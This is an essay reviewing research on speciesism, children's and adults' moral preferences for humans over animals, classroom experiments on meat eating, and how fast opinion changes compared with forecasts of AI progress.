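In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed the Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire that researchers have since given to children and AI models. They wrote 27 statements with advice from Singer and other scholars, tested them on 1,108 Americans and kept six. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements include "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and claims that it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses or trade them like possessions. Agreeing that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights lowers a person's speciesism score.

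The average score was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint, so the typical person mildly disagreed with speciesism. But the final scale leaves out statements about whether it is wrong to eat meat, fish or eggs. Answers to those statements formed a separate cluster that was only moderately related to answers on the remaining statements. Someone can object to circuses and see nothing wrong with eating bacon, so a low score is weak evidence that a person would give up anything for farm animals.

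When 333 people answered the same questions again four weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.88 with their earlier ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They were evidently reporting a settled attitude rather than a mood. But four weeks is far too short to show that the attitude is fixed. Support for a political party is learned, and most people would also name the same party a month later.

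In a separate sample of 242 people, speciesism correlated with sexism (0.41), racism (0.32), homophobia (0.17) and social dominance orientation (0.42), which is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Once Caviola and colleagues adjusted for this preference, the link with racism disappeared and the link with sexism fell by half. They conclude that speciesism is a prejudice with the same roots as the others. The decline of racism and sexism in many societies is still only mildly encouraging for animals. A correlation of 0.32 means that racism accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in speciesism, so plenty of people who reject racism still rank animals far below humans.

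Results from the scale give less support to the hope that knowledge and careful thinking are enough to reduce speciesism. Education had no relation to speciesism in this sample. People who said they were willing to reconsider their beliefs scored only slightly lower, and that difference disappeared after the adjustment for hierarchy. Empathy had a stronger relation to speciesism, with a correlation of −0.46 that weakened to −0.31 after the same adjustment. A questionnaire about thinking style is a poor substitute for years of reflection, but these results are a reason not to assume that open-minded people end up caring about animals.

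### When the animal is as capable as the human

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people favor humans only because humans can reason and plan, as many would say, or also because of their species. The study described chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans who had the same mental abilities and felt pain equally. One human and one chimpanzee had a deadly disease, and there was medicine for only one of them.

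When a human and a chimpanzee both had the higher of two ability levels, 78 percent of 250 Americans favored the human, 3 percent favored the chimpanzee, and the rest thought the two choices equally right. Sixty-six percent still favored the human when the chimpanzee was more capable. In another experiment, which included chimpanzees and humans whom scientists had made much more intelligent, 85 percent favored the human when the human was more capable, 70 percent when the two were equal, and 53 percent when the chimpanzee was more capable.

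Ability clearly affects the choice, but most of the preference remains without any difference in ability. The researchers left out people who still rated the chimpanzee as less intelligent after reading that it wasn't, but in the first experiment, including them didn't change the pattern. Participants could have had other reasons for their choice, such as imagining a family grieving for the human, which the scenario did not rule out.

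Some philosophers reply that a severely disabled human has full moral status because members of our species can usually reason. To test whether people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans were typically as intelligent as humans, and others that they were typically no more intelligent than monkeys. The description made no significant difference, with 55 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other favoring humans over Atlans. When the alternative was a monkey, 85 percent favored the human.

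People also thought it more acceptable to harm monkeys. In a later experiment, 57 percent would harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35 percent would harm an extraterrestrial called an Atlan, although participants rated the two species as about equally intelligent and equally similar to us. Loyalty to our own species can't explain the difference, because an Atlan isn't human either. Something about the category "animal" lowers people's concern further. People could have learned this attitude by living in a society that uses animals, or inherited it, since our ancestors hunted animals and never met extraterrestrials.

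Loyalty to one's own species explains some of the preference for humans. In an experiment about a locked research facility, 79 percent of participants thought a human with food should give it to the trapped humans rather than to equally capable chimpanzees. But 60 percent thought a chimpanzee in the same position should feed the chimpanzees. Many of these people seem to think that everyone should look after their own kind, not that humans matter more from every point of view.

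A rescue is also very different from farming, in which people inflict the harm themselves. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) found that people are more willing to harm animals than humans for a greater good, even when the animals can think and suffer more than some of the humans. These scenarios are closer to farming, but the harm still serves a larger benefit than cheaper food.

### What children choose

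Wilks and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two imaginary sinking boats they would save. With a person on one boat and a dog on the other, 35 percent of the children saved the person, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85 percent saved the person and 8 percent the dog. When the animal was a pig, 57 percent of children and 93 percent of adults saved the person. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71 percent of children saved the dogs and 61 percent of adults saved the person.

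The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did, so a higher opinion of animals' minds does not explain their choices. Nor were they simply choosing the larger number, because leaving out children who would save ten plates over a person made no difference. To test whether the children were reporting whom they liked best rather than what they thought was right, Wilks and colleagues asked another 61 children what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. The answers were similar, though slightly more favorable to humans.

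Adults might still put humans first more often because intelligence matters more to them. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the United States and Spain with a story about magical snow that made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. Each choice was scored −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey.

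| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults favored the person more than children did even when the monkey was as smart as the person, so a greater respect for intelligence can't fully explain the difference. When the monkey was smarter than any human, children in both countries tended to save it.

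Children who answered at random would also average close to zero, and so look unprejudiced. The researchers excluded children who twice failed the same question about the story, and children who were guessing would not have favored the very smart monkey so clearly. But a few confused children could still have made the gap look larger than it is.

The gap between children and adults was also no longer significant when there were five monkeys on the other boat. Spanish adults split almost evenly between saving one less smart person and five equally limited monkeys. Their preference for humans was strong but had a limit, unlike that of the Americans who chose one person over 100 dogs.

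In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study in Poland, where they thought Catholic teaching might make people more speciesist. They used LEGO figures to ask children aged 6 to 9 which track a runaway train should take, and whether a human, a dog or a chimpanzee should get a snack. Again, the children favored humans less strongly than adults did, even when only a snack was at stake. Both groups favored humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs, although chimpanzees are our closer relatives. Familiarity with dogs may explain this. In the first American study, children who regularly spent time with dogs tended to favor them over humans, while other children tended to favor humans, but the smaller follow-up didn't confirm the difference.

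### When the attitude changes

Wilks and colleagues found no increase in the preference for humans between the ages of 5 and 9, so most of the change probably happens later. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) compared 119 British children, about ten years old on average, with adults aged 18 to 21 and 29 to 59. The children thought people should treat pigs as well as they treat other humans, while both adult groups thought pigs should be treated worse than humans or dogs. All three groups had almost identical views on how dogs should be treated.

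The children also found eating meat less acceptable than the adults did, although 87 percent of them were not vegetarian, vegan or pescatarian. When asked to sort pictures into food, pets and objects, the children classed a farm animal as food about as often as they classed it as a pet. Among the adults who chose either food or pet, 67 percent of the younger group and 80 percent of the older group chose food. The instructions asked what people do with the animal, so these answers partly measure knowledge. A more telling difference is that adults who classed the animal as food also tended to think that pigs deserved worse treatment, whereas the children showed no reliable link between the two.

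The results fit a change during adolescence better than a difference between generations. If the children were kinder to pigs only because they belong to a newer generation, the 18-to-21-year-olds should have been kinder than the older adults, but they gave pigs the lowest ratings of all. *Becoming Speciesist* also cites research suggesting that adolescents are particularly inclined to downgrade animals. However, all of these studies compare people of different ages rather than following the same children as they grow up.

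### The meat paradox

Most people eat animals but don't want to hurt them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to live with it is to believe that the animals we eat don't have much of a mind, and several experiments suggest that people adjust their beliefs in this way.

In a 2011 study by the psychologists Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian, people who read that locals in Papua New Guinea eat a type of tree kangaroo judged the animal less able to suffer than people who read nothing about eating it. In experiments Bastian and others published in 2012, people who expected to eat beef or lamb in a few minutes judged cattle and sheep to have less of a mind than people who expected to eat fruit did. Loughnan and others had already found that people who had just eaten dried beef expressed less moral concern for animals than people who had eaten cashews. These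 experiments were small and don't show how long such effects last, but they suggest that eating animals influences what people believe about them, as well as the reverse.

*Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people are too skeptical about animal sentience. This supports the hope that correcting the mistake would help animals.

But people can accept a fact and give it no weight. In 2016 Jared Piazza and Loughnan found that telling people an animal was highly intelligent raised the moral standing they gave to tapirs and to an invented species, but not to pigs. In another of their experiments, participants predicted that learning about pigs' intelligence would make people care more, but those who considered the same information themselves remained largely unconcerned. The capacity-matched dilemmas also suggest that people can disregard facts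 they accept.

Children who eat meat face the same paradox but may not yet know how to resolve it. *Values Over Virtues* (2025) argues that they learn to eat some animals while caring about others by observing how important food is in their culture. If so, a child who grew up with good meat substitutes would have less reason to learn that pigs don't matter.

### How much of the preference is learned

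An attitude that first appears in adolescence isn't necessarily learned, since some inherited traits, such as beards, also appear then. But children favor some human groups over others by preschool age, so if people inherited a strong preference for their own species, we might expect to see it by then too.

Culture has already influenced young children too, so their attitudes don't show us human nature apart from culture. Many grow up with picture books and cartoons about talking pigs, and may not know where bacon comes from. Adults have taught them to love animals, so their attitude could be as much a product of upbringing as that of adults who eat pork. Wilks and colleagues acknowledge that the urban American children they studied mostly encountered animals as friendly characters like these.

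These children still showed some preference for humans, saving one person over one pig about three times as often as the reverse. The results best fit a modest preference that appears early and that culture then makes much stronger. Wilks and colleagues hold roughly this view, which is more plausible than the view that speciesism is entirely innate or entirely learned.

If most of the adult preference is learned, someone reflecting on her values might notice that she thinks less of pigs than of dogs because she grew up among people who eat pigs. She could then discount that opinion, as she might discount a cigarette company's praise of tobacco. But knowing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false, since people also learn that slavery is wrong. An adult may have good reasons for favoring humans that a child lacks, such as a better understanding of how a person's death affects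 those who depended on them. And if speciesism is learned, parents, schools or AI tutors could reinforce it as easily as they could stop teaching it.

If part of the preference would survive any upbringing, idealized values would probably still put humans first in an emergency. This matters for medical experiments, where human lives may depend on harming animals. It matters much less for battery cages, which only save money. Even someone who heavily discounts a hen's suffering can oppose them. The rescue dilemmas can't show how heavily people discount animal suffering, because participants never have to weigh an animal's life against a slightly cheaper meal.

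More thought might also change which animals people favor without making them treat animals equally. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people tend to distinguish between animals by likability when they think emotionally and by moral status when they deliberate. A more thoughtful person might therefore stop favoring cute animals but still rank chickens near the bottom in moral status.

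### A study that could tell the readings apart

The most informative study would follow the same children from about age 5 into their twenties, in communities that use animals very differently. It could include Jain families in India, families that raise livestock, and city families that buy meat in shops. Each year, researchers would repeat the capacity-matched dilemmas and add choices between an animal's welfare and some small human pleasure.

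If children learn speciesism from how people around them use animals, farm children should strongly favor humans from an early age, and this preference should change little as children in Jain families grow up. If the preference strengthens simply because children grow older, it should do so at about the same age in every community. A preference for humans that remained in every community would be a good candidate for the part of speciesism that upbringing can't remove.

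Parents also pass on genes and temperament, so researchers would learn most from adopted children and from families who changed their diet or moved off a farm. The comparisons so far come from the United States, Britain, Poland and Spain, and Caviola and colleagues warn that attitudes could develop very differently outside the West. Because every child learns something about animals from other people, even a worldwide study could show only how far upbringing can weaken the preference for humans, not what people would feel without any such teaching.

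## Experiments on whether reflection changes how people treat animals

Upbringing may explain much of how adults regard pigs, but the hope that idealized values would protect animals depends on what adults do when they reflect. At least two of Bryan Caplan's acquaintances changed their minds after following a debate about animal ethics. Experiments with hundreds of students give better evidence of how often this happens and whether people who change their minds also change what they eat.

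### A week on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, describe what they believe was the first controlled trial of whether ordinary philosophy teaching changes how students behave outside the classroom. Singer and Cokelet had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected the teaching to make students buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel had spent years studying the behavior of ethics professors and expected no measurable change.

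The trial covered 1,143 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half spent one week studying the ethics of eating meat. They read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms, and discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with farm footage, and about a third watched all of it. The other students read and discussed an article by Singer on giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Assignment was only roughly random because students chose their own class times, but they couldn't have known which groups would discuss which topic.

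About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus meal-card records for 495 students and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied meat. It stayed at 52 percent among those who had studied charity.

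Schwitzgebel had therefore been wrong. The drop was about one meat purchase in eight, and it showed no sign of fading over the several weeks of records. Only one student's purchases clearly suggested a conversion to vegetarianism, so the change came from many students cutting down a little.

A second measure showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a new vegan menu. Only a third used it, and 10 percent of the users in each group bought something without meat. With so few vouchers used, this test could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

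Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the lesson with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 percent, but barely changed among students outside the courses. The purchase results are less certain than in the first trial because the researchers had records for only 113 of the students who took the lesson. The comparison students also came from outside the courses, so people who sign up for philosophy might have changed their diets that term for some other reason. The pandemic prevented a planned follow-up of a year or more.

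### Argument or company

These results support the idealization argument only if students responded to reasons. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel attributed the first result mostly to social influence, partly to the film and least to rational argument, though his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion of meat was a vegetarian, and some told their students so.

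The replication tested both suspicions. Most of its teaching assistants ate meat, and their students cut their meat purchases about as much as the vegetarians' students did. Half of the groups watched the film, which made no detectable difference to their opinions. Meat's share of all purchases, large and small, fell from 30 to 21 percent with the film and from 30 to 25 percent without it. The smaller drop was only just statistically significant. Reading and discussion therefore seem enough to change opinions, and probably enough to change some meals.

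But which group a student was in still mattered. In the first trial, every group that studied meat had the same article, yet agreement with its conclusion ranged from 27 percent under one teaching assistant to 59 percent under another. In the replication, 39 percent of students anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, with rates ranging from 5 percent in one group to 79 percent in another. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to lead others to pledge too.

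If groups can reach such different conclusions after an hour of discussion, extrapolation may not give one answer. Yudkowsky's AI would model people growing up and arguing together, so it would have to decide who argues with whom, and that decision could determine what people "would want".

Reflection can also strengthen people's attachment to what they have. After reading Singer's case against luxuries, the charity students were slightly less inclined to avoid buying them than the students who had studied meat. They may have resented the challenge, or better understood how much they would have to give up. Meat eaters could respond to a demanding argument in the same way, though the students who studied meat mostly didn't.

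### Longer follow-ups and pooled results

The longest follow-up comes from Occidental College, also in California, where the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave some economics classes a lecture of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarize an early analysis of 215 students, in which meat's share of lunches and dinners fell from about 58 to 54 percent and then drifted back over the academic year. A later analysis with much more data, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The students ate less chicken and fish as well as less beef, so they weren't simply replacing beef with smaller animals. But because the lecture was about climate and health, the results can't show how long the effect of an argument about animals would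 last.

Most attempts to change diets have done worse. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only randomized trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the attempt began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If people ate meat at ten meals a week on average, with a standard deviation of five, that would be about a third of a meal a week. Appeals to animal welfare had an effect of 0.03, or about one meal every seven weeks in the same example.

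Even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Green and colleagues corrected for this bias, the overall effect fell to 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy* estimates from the uncorrected figure that about one person cuts down for every 50 approached.

Reinstein (2025), in *Can we do useful meta-analysis*, reports that outside evaluators of the meta-analysis could not find a reproducible search strategy. They also objected that the researchers had entered 0.01 wherever a study reported "no effect" without a number. Green answered that the literature was too large and varied for a standard search, and that the team's judgment calls were defensible. Commenting on *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of the research, he adds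 that 95 of the 112 individual results were not statistically significant, though many trials were too small to detect a modest change. Rigorous evaluations published by nonprofits such as The Humane League found a small backlash on average.

Many of these trials tested leaflets, short videos or cafeteria signs. Reading a leaflet involves much less reflection than arguing with classmates for an hour, so the pooled figure doesn't refute the Riverside results, but it is a reason to treat them with caution. When Green and colleagues added studies that narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20, so a fully randomized version of the Riverside trial might well find a smaller change.

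### People who reflect for a living

Philosophers have had much longer to think. In 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* recorded 1,764 answers from philosophers on whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. Forty-seven percent said only that both are permissible, 24 percent ruled out eating animals but allowed products such as milk and eggs, and 17 percent ruled out both. The rest gave mixed or other answers.

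Disagreement about animal minds can't explain most of this split. Of the philosophers who answered a separate question, 89 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that cats are conscious, and 65 percent said the same of fish. So many of them must believe both that animals have experiences and that people may eat animals. An AI that acted only where reflective people agree would find no agreement among these philosophers that meat eating should end.

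There might be more agreement on ending factory farms. The phrase "ordinary circumstances" doesn't specify how the animal lived, so a philosopher who would eat a sheep raised on a hillside could still condemn keeping hens in battery cages. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a widespread consensus among philosophers who write about meat that the typical North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. But those philosophers may have chosen the topic because they already cared about animals.

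*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about their views and conduct. Sixty percent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and about 20 percent of the other professors. Yet there was no statistically significant difference among the three groups in the share who said they had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

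Ethicists were, however, more likely to claim that they never ate the meat of mammals. *Do ethicists eat less meat* (2009), an early account of the survey, puts the figures at 25.5 percent for ethicists and 13.7 percent for professors outside philosophy. Ethicists were about 40 percentage points more likely than those professors to condemn eating such meat, but only 12 points more likely to say they had given it up. Even if every ethicist who abstained also condemned eating it, more than half of those who condemned it still ate some.

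They weren't all inconsistent, since the question was about eating meat regularly and some may have eaten it rarely. Others may not have thought it very wrong. A commenter on the blog post *Young female philosophers must feel bad* (2010) considers eating meat slightly bad, on par with driving a gas-guzzling car, and remarks that people often do things they think are a little bad. Such mild disapproval resembles the disapproval of slavery that Brown found among people who did nothing about it.

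Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the ethicists' results differ from the students'. Professors may follow the habits of colleagues who eat meat, whereas a class discussion can change what students think other students do. Or the professors may have already made any changes when they were students, in which case we can learn little about the effect of later reflection by comparing them with their colleagues. The survey also can't show that studying ethics caused the difference in opinion, because people who worry about harming animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

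Panels chosen by lot reduce that problem, though people can still decline the invitation. None of the well-documented ones seems to have considered whether to farm animals at all. The closest is probably the 160-member citizens' council on food that the German parliament set up in 2023. After several months of meetings with experts, it recommended animal welfare labels and a levy on animal products to pay for better conditions on farms. The members were ordinary people, and they were willing to make everyone pay something. But their recommendations weren't binding, and better farm conditions ask much less of people than Rachels does.

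### Belief, conduct and what an AI would follow

In the Riverside trials, opinions and purchases both moved toward protecting animals, but the students with the most favorable opinions often weren't the ones who bought the least meat. In the first trial, the correlation between a student's view of factory-farmed meat and the share of their later purchases that contained meat was only −0.13, so these views accounted for less than 2 percent of the differences between students. In the replication, students who said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month still bought meat in 32 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 47 percent for everyone else.

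An AI that learned these students' wishes from their purchases would serve them slightly fewer burgers. If it relied on their answers in the replication, it would conclude that a small majority thought eating those burgers was wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal gives more weight to the answers, because it counts the kind of person someone hopes to be, while purchases also reflect hunger, habit and what the cafeteria sells. But students could answer without changing what they ate, and they may have written what they thought a philosophy professor wanted to read, despite the promise of anonymity. The weak link between their answers and their purchases is also a reason to doubt that all of them had formed a settled wish.

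The pledge is more informative than either, because it let students deliberately choose a small sacrifice. A third of those who filled in the later questionnaire said they had made the pledge and kept it for the full day, in a population where probably fewer than one in twenty was vegetarian. If they were telling the truth, many people who won't change their diet on their own would accept help changing it. Reflection may also affect what people want from governments. In a randomized trial with 1,845 French students, a three-hour climate workshop raised support for burdensome policies, including a beef tax and a meat-free canteen, by 7 percentage points.

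Conduct can also influence belief, which makes it harder to treat belief as a purer guide than conduct. Bagus, Thiede and colleagues argue in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* that adolescents who eat meat become more speciesist as they try to align their moral judgments with their diet. Nearly everyone in the classroom trials had already been through that process. They reflected for an hour in a society where eating meat is normal, and most of them kept buying it afterward.

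Idealized values are supposed to correct for such pressures, drawing on far more knowledge and time than any student or professor has had. The classroom trials are modest evidence that people move toward protecting animals when they begin to think about how animals are treated. The trials can't show how far people would move with more reflection, and the philosophers' disagreement is a reason not to assume everyone would favor full protection.

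None of these trials gave people a substitute they liked as much as meat. A trial that did could separate students who reject the argument from those who accept it but don't want to give up meat. If most of the resistance came from the second group, an AI that could make meat without animals could give them what they say they want without requiring them to change what they eat.

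## How fast moral attitudes change, and how fast AI is moving

A week of teaching raised the share of Riverside students who condemned factory-farmed meat by at least 14 percentage points. Whole countries usually take years to change that much. If people will treat animals better only after changing their minds, it matters a lot whether that happens before AI gives them much more power to act on their present attitudes.

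### Two ways for opinion to change

A population's average opinion can change because individuals change their minds. It can also change even if nobody does, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this second process cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born around the same time.

Cohort replacement changes public opinion slowly. Suppose newcomers replace 2 percent of adults each year and are 15 points more favorable to some reform than the people they replace. Average opinion then moves by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points a year, so a 30-point change takes a century. The 2 percent rate is high for the United States, where a little over 1 percent of adults die each year and roughly 1.5 percent turn 18.

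The calculation also assumes that each generation is more favorable than the one before. If later generations only matched today's young adults, support would rise by 7 or 8 points as older people died and then stop, assuming opinion varies evenly by age.

### What happens when researchers ask the same people again

Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they can't show which individuals changed. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kiley and Vaisey used surveys conducted between 2006 and 2014, in which the same American adults answered questions three times over four years. They examined 183 measures of opinion and behavior, on subjects such as race, abortion, religion and government spending.

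Their test compares two predictions. If people really change their minds, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it already includes any change. If people have settled views and merely waver, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

third answer = a + b × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

where a, b and w are estimated from the data. A w of 0.5 means settled views, and a w near 1 means lasting change. For most questions w was between 0.5 and 0.6.

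One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all 257 were only wavering, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on about 40 percent of the measures. On most of the others, lasting change affected less than 1 percent of people over two years.

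The study covers only a few years of each person's life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and challenges the conclusion that adults rarely change. It also points to growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life events.

Questions about gay rights were the clearest exception in the American data. All six showed lasting change, at a time when Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favor of same-sex marriage. National support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021, or about 1.7 points a year. In 1996, adults under 30 were about 27 points more supportive than those 65 or older. If 2 percent of the adult population is replaced each year, a gap that size produces about 0.5 points of change a year, or 13 to 14 of the 43 points. So younger generations replacing older ones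 accounts for roughly a third of the change, and people changing their minds accounts for the rest. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach, who analyzed surveys from 1988 to 2010, also attributed most of the change to individuals changing their minds.

Support for legal marijuana rose by about 15 points during the eight years Kiley and Vaisey studied. Their view that it grew mainly through cohort replacement is hard to believe, because replacement alone could have caused that rise only if newcomers were more than 90 points more favorable than the people they replaced. They probably reached this view because, as they acknowledge, their model absorbs a shift that everyone makes in the same direction into the constant a and does not count it as people changing their minds. Their results are good evidence that adults seldom change their views relative to one another, but weaker evidence that a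 whole country can't change its views together.

### Animal testing and fur

Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether various practices are morally acceptable, including medical testing on animals. In 2001, 65 percent accepted such testing, according to Rise for Animals, which campaigns against it. The share was 62 percent a few years later, when Kiefer wrote in *Americans Unruffled by Animal Testing* that animal rights did not resonate with most Americans. By 2023 the share had fallen to 48 percent, according to NAVS's *Recent Gallup Poll Shows the Movement Towards Compassion Continues to Grow*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it was 45 percent in May 2026, the lowest on record.

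Americans' acceptance of fur has hardly changed. About 60 percent accepted buying and wearing it in 2001, and 57 percent did in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, so the difference could easily be chance.

In 2001 slightly more Americans accepted medical testing on animals than accepted fur, as one would expect from weighing the benefits, but now 12 points fewer accept testing than fur. Greater concern for animals alone wouldn't explain this reversal. It should have turned people against fur at least as much as against testing, because fur is a luxury with good substitutes, while many people believe that animal tests save lives. Testing may have come to look less necessary. In 2022, for example, Congress dropped the requirement to test new drugs on animals. Some people may also distrust drug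 companies more than they used to, but neither change would lead them to treat hens better.

The newest figures may also reflect stricter moral attitudes in general. Between 2025 and 2026, acceptance fell significantly for five of the 20 behaviors that Gallup tracks, including birth control and gambling. So the small drops in acceptance of fur and animal testing over the same period are weak evidence of growing concern for animals.

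Americans' acceptance of animal testing has fallen 20 points since 2001, or 0.8 points a year. Cohort replacement could explain the whole fall only if the young adults entering the population were 40 points less accepting than the older people they replaced. Few age gaps on animal issues are that large. In the Swiss vote on factory farming, support was 16 points higher among people under 30 than among those 70 or older. A gap of that size would account for about 8 of the 20 points, so many Americans probably changed their minds about testing.

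Age gaps are also hard to interpret, because young people may be more protective only because they are young. If Swiss voters turn against such initiatives as they age, each generation will do the same and support won't grow. The kindness toward pigs that psychologists found in ten-year-olds may also fade with age, since 18-to-21-year-olds did not share it. Following one generation through repeated polls helps, but a steady trend would still have more than one possible explanation, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year.

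Age alone can't explain the trend, at least for animal testing. The median American was about 35 in 2001 and is about 39 now. If people became more accepting of testing as they grew older, acceptance should have risen as the population aged, but it fell by a lot.

### The speed of AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. They double about four times in the time it takes acceptance of animal testing to fall by one point.

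The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Largely because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define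 this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Such forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved a forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A revision of a year or more makes little difference to a process that takes a century, but it could halve the time left for a campaign.

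Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares projections from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the projected tasks are 33 and 41 times as long as those the models actually complete 80% of the time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work is behind but improving at the benchmark pace, short timelines are delayed by only about a year and a half. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

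### Years needed and years available

Nobody knows how much time people will have to change their attitudes before AI gives them much greater power, so the table below uses two, ten and thirty years. Two years roughly matches the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Thirty years fits the view that AI will take decades to spread through the economy even if the technology advances quickly.

| Pace of change | Points in 2 years | Points in 10 years | Points in 30 years | Years to move 30 points |
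|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort replacement with a 15-point gap (0.3 a year) | 0.6 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Acceptance of animal testing (0.8 a year) | 1.6 | 8 | 24 | 38 |
| Support for same-sex marriage (1.7 a year) | 3.4 | 17 | 51 | 18 |

The Swiss initiative won 37 percent of the vote, 13 points short of a majority. If the age gap in support is entirely a difference between generations, younger voters replacing older ones would add those points in about 40 years. If support grew as fast as it did for same-sex marriage, it would take about eight years. Even that pace, one of the fastest in recent moral opinion, would be too slow for the shortest AI timeline, but it would be fast enough if people had a decade.

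The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because people could still change their minds after a superhuman AI researcher arrived. They would run out of time only if something then fixed their values or practices in place. But it is also too optimistic, because behavior can lag behind opinion. Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before they did much about it, and Americans who have turned against animal testing still take the medicines it helped develop.

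### Sudden shifts in opinion

Averages over 25 years can hide sudden changes. People may keep quiet about an unpopular view until they learn that others share it, and then many can speak up within a few years. Party leaders can also prompt such a change, as they did on same-sex marriage.

The same signal could backfire for animals. Gallup finds that Republicans are already 23 percentage points more likely than Democrats to accept fur, but only eight points more likely to accept animal testing. If one party campaigned against factory farming, supporters of the other might defend it.

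The campaign for same-sex marriage also had an advantage that campaigns for farm animals lack. Millions of people learned that a friend, child or colleague was gay, and had to reconcile their beliefs with their love for that person.

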